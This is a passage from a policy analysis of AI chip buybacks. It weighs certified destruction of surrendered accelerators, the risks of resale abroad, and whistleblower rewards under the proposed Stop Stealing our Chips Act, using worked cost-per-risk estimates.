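A small leak of surrendered chips could cancel the scheme's reduction in risk. With a risk weight of 0.1, the plain offer removes the equivalent of 3,000 average chips in any one year. If 700 of the 100,000 chips, under 1%, leaked from the warehouse to buyers whose chips have a weight of 4.5, they would add the equivalent of 3,150 average chips and leave the total risk slightly higher than before.

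Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, broken, defective, surplus and retired chips all count as functional until the treaty's technical agency has arranged for their destruction to be certified. No government may destroy chips without oversight. Officials must use a method the agency has approved and record the result in a certificate, and nobody may salvage or resell components without express permission. The draft leaves the approved methods to a later annex.

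Counting a dead chip as a working one keeps an owner from hiding the secret sale of 50 chips by reporting that they burned out. The draft also requires governments to update their registers of monitored clusters at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, so a missing chip stays on the list until someone accounts for it.

A buyback could adopt these rules by contract, without a treaty. The sponsor would record each serial number at the owner's site, seal the crates, check the numbers again on arrival and test the chips. Two officials from different agencies could then watch the destruction and sign the certificate that releases the final payment. Shredding the boards is more reliable than disabling them, since a skilled workshop may be able to move working parts from a disabled board onto another one.

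The salvage rule costs the sponsor money if it means shredding everything, because memory is scarce and the parts of a surrendered server have resale value. The sponsor could reasonably allow the sale of cabinets, power supplies and ordinary processors while destroying the accelerators and their memory, much as the American car scheme let scrapyards sell most parts but not the engine.

The rules could also make a buyback more attractive. If an owner has to keep failed chips in a locked room until an inspector comes, the chips become a liability, like an old caesium irradiator, and free collection may be enough to persuade the owner to give them up.

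### Resale abroad

A sponsor short of money might want to sell the surrendered chips overseas instead of shredding them. If it pays $1 billion for 100,000 chips and resells them at $8,000 each, the net cost is $200 million. That is about $2,200 for each of the 90,000 H100-equivalent-years removed from the country, a fifth of the original figure.

But the chips are still running, so no capacity has been removed worldwide and a cost per unit removed is meaningless. The risk may even have grown. If a chip moves from a university, where its risk weight is 0.1, to a buyer whose chips have a weight of 1, its risk rises tenfold. The same applies when a chipmaker gives trade-in credit for old servers and its dealer exports them.

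A sale abroad could reduce risk if the buyer put the chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues would presume approval for transfers between countries in the treaty, provided both governments coordinated the route, custody and receipt with the technical agency. A buyback without such arrangements should not count exported chips as retired.

### Paying for information instead

The same money could reward people who report hidden or smuggled chips. The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would reward people who report violations of American export controls. A person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the amount collected. Foreigners would be eligible, but federal employees reporting as part of their jobs and people on certain sanctions and export blacklists would not. Informants could report anonymously, though the Commerce Department might require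 their names before paying.

The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employee whose firm retaliated could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. Fines would finance the reward fund, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), who is one of the bill's two original sponsors.

The bill is not law. The House version cleared its committee by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and the Senate passed its own version on 20 May, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The full House does not appear to have voted on it since. Eastland's early-December list of three chip bills due to go into the annual defence package did not include it.

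A reward that works can be very cheap. Suppose a tip exposes a firm with 2,000 smuggled H100s, officials seize them and the firm pays a $50 million fine. The informant gets between $5 million and $15 million, which the fine covers. If 90% of the retirements are additional, three years of use are avoided, half the capacity is refilled and the risk weight is 4.5, the seizure removes 12,150 units of risk. Even the largest reward comes to about $1,200 a unit.

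This is a successful case, though, and the figure leaves out investigators' wages and the tips that led nowhere. A fine on an American exporter also doesn't affect chips already running in China. Its benefit is that fewer chips follow, which could still be substantial. The bill's lead sponsor cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Early information matters too. Lawfare describes how TSMC reported an export violation only after an outside research firm found that a Huawei chip seemed to have come from its factories, by which time millions of chips had gone to China.

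Some of the bill's details are poorly suited to hidden chips. The programme is meant to reward tips that lead to fines or forfeited property, but the clause on awards mentions only fines. An informant who leads officials to a warehouse of chips owned by a bankrupt shell company might therefore get nothing. Compliance and audit staff, who are often best placed to notice missing chips, generally have to report internally and wait 120 days before they can qualify, which is long enough to move a cluster abroad. Because the reward is a share of the fine, an informant may also gain by letting a violation grow, although the department must consider timeliness.

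The bill also covers only breaches of export law. A university that keeps ungoverned H100s in its own building has broken no rule, so there is nothing to report. Rewards could replace a buyback of such chips only if a law first required owners to declare them or give them up.

Scher and colleagues' ratings suggest that the two kinds of payment suit different targets. Compensation scores best for small domestic clusters. They rate whistleblower programmes only somewhat useful there, but very useful for checking on another country, because even a secretive state project needs many staff. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

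A location check is another way to buy information, and probably the cheapest. The software was estimated to cost $1 million, which would buy nine units through the plain buyback at $111,000 each. To match that, the check would need to keep nine H100-equivalents of average danger out of smugglers' hands for one year, though it would do nothing about secret training at an approved address.

Rewards for informants could also make a buyback cheaper. Suppose a ban is in force and a firm is hiding 50 H100s that are worth $800,000 to it. The fine is $2 million, and the firm thinks it has a 5% chance of getting caught. Its expected fine is $100,000, so keeping the chips is worth $700,000 and it refuses a buyback at $10,000 a chip, or $500,000. If rewards raise the chance of getting caught to 20%, the expected fine is $400,000, keeping the chips is worth $400,000, and the firm should take the offer.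 The rewards would have no effect in a firm where only the owner knows about the chips.
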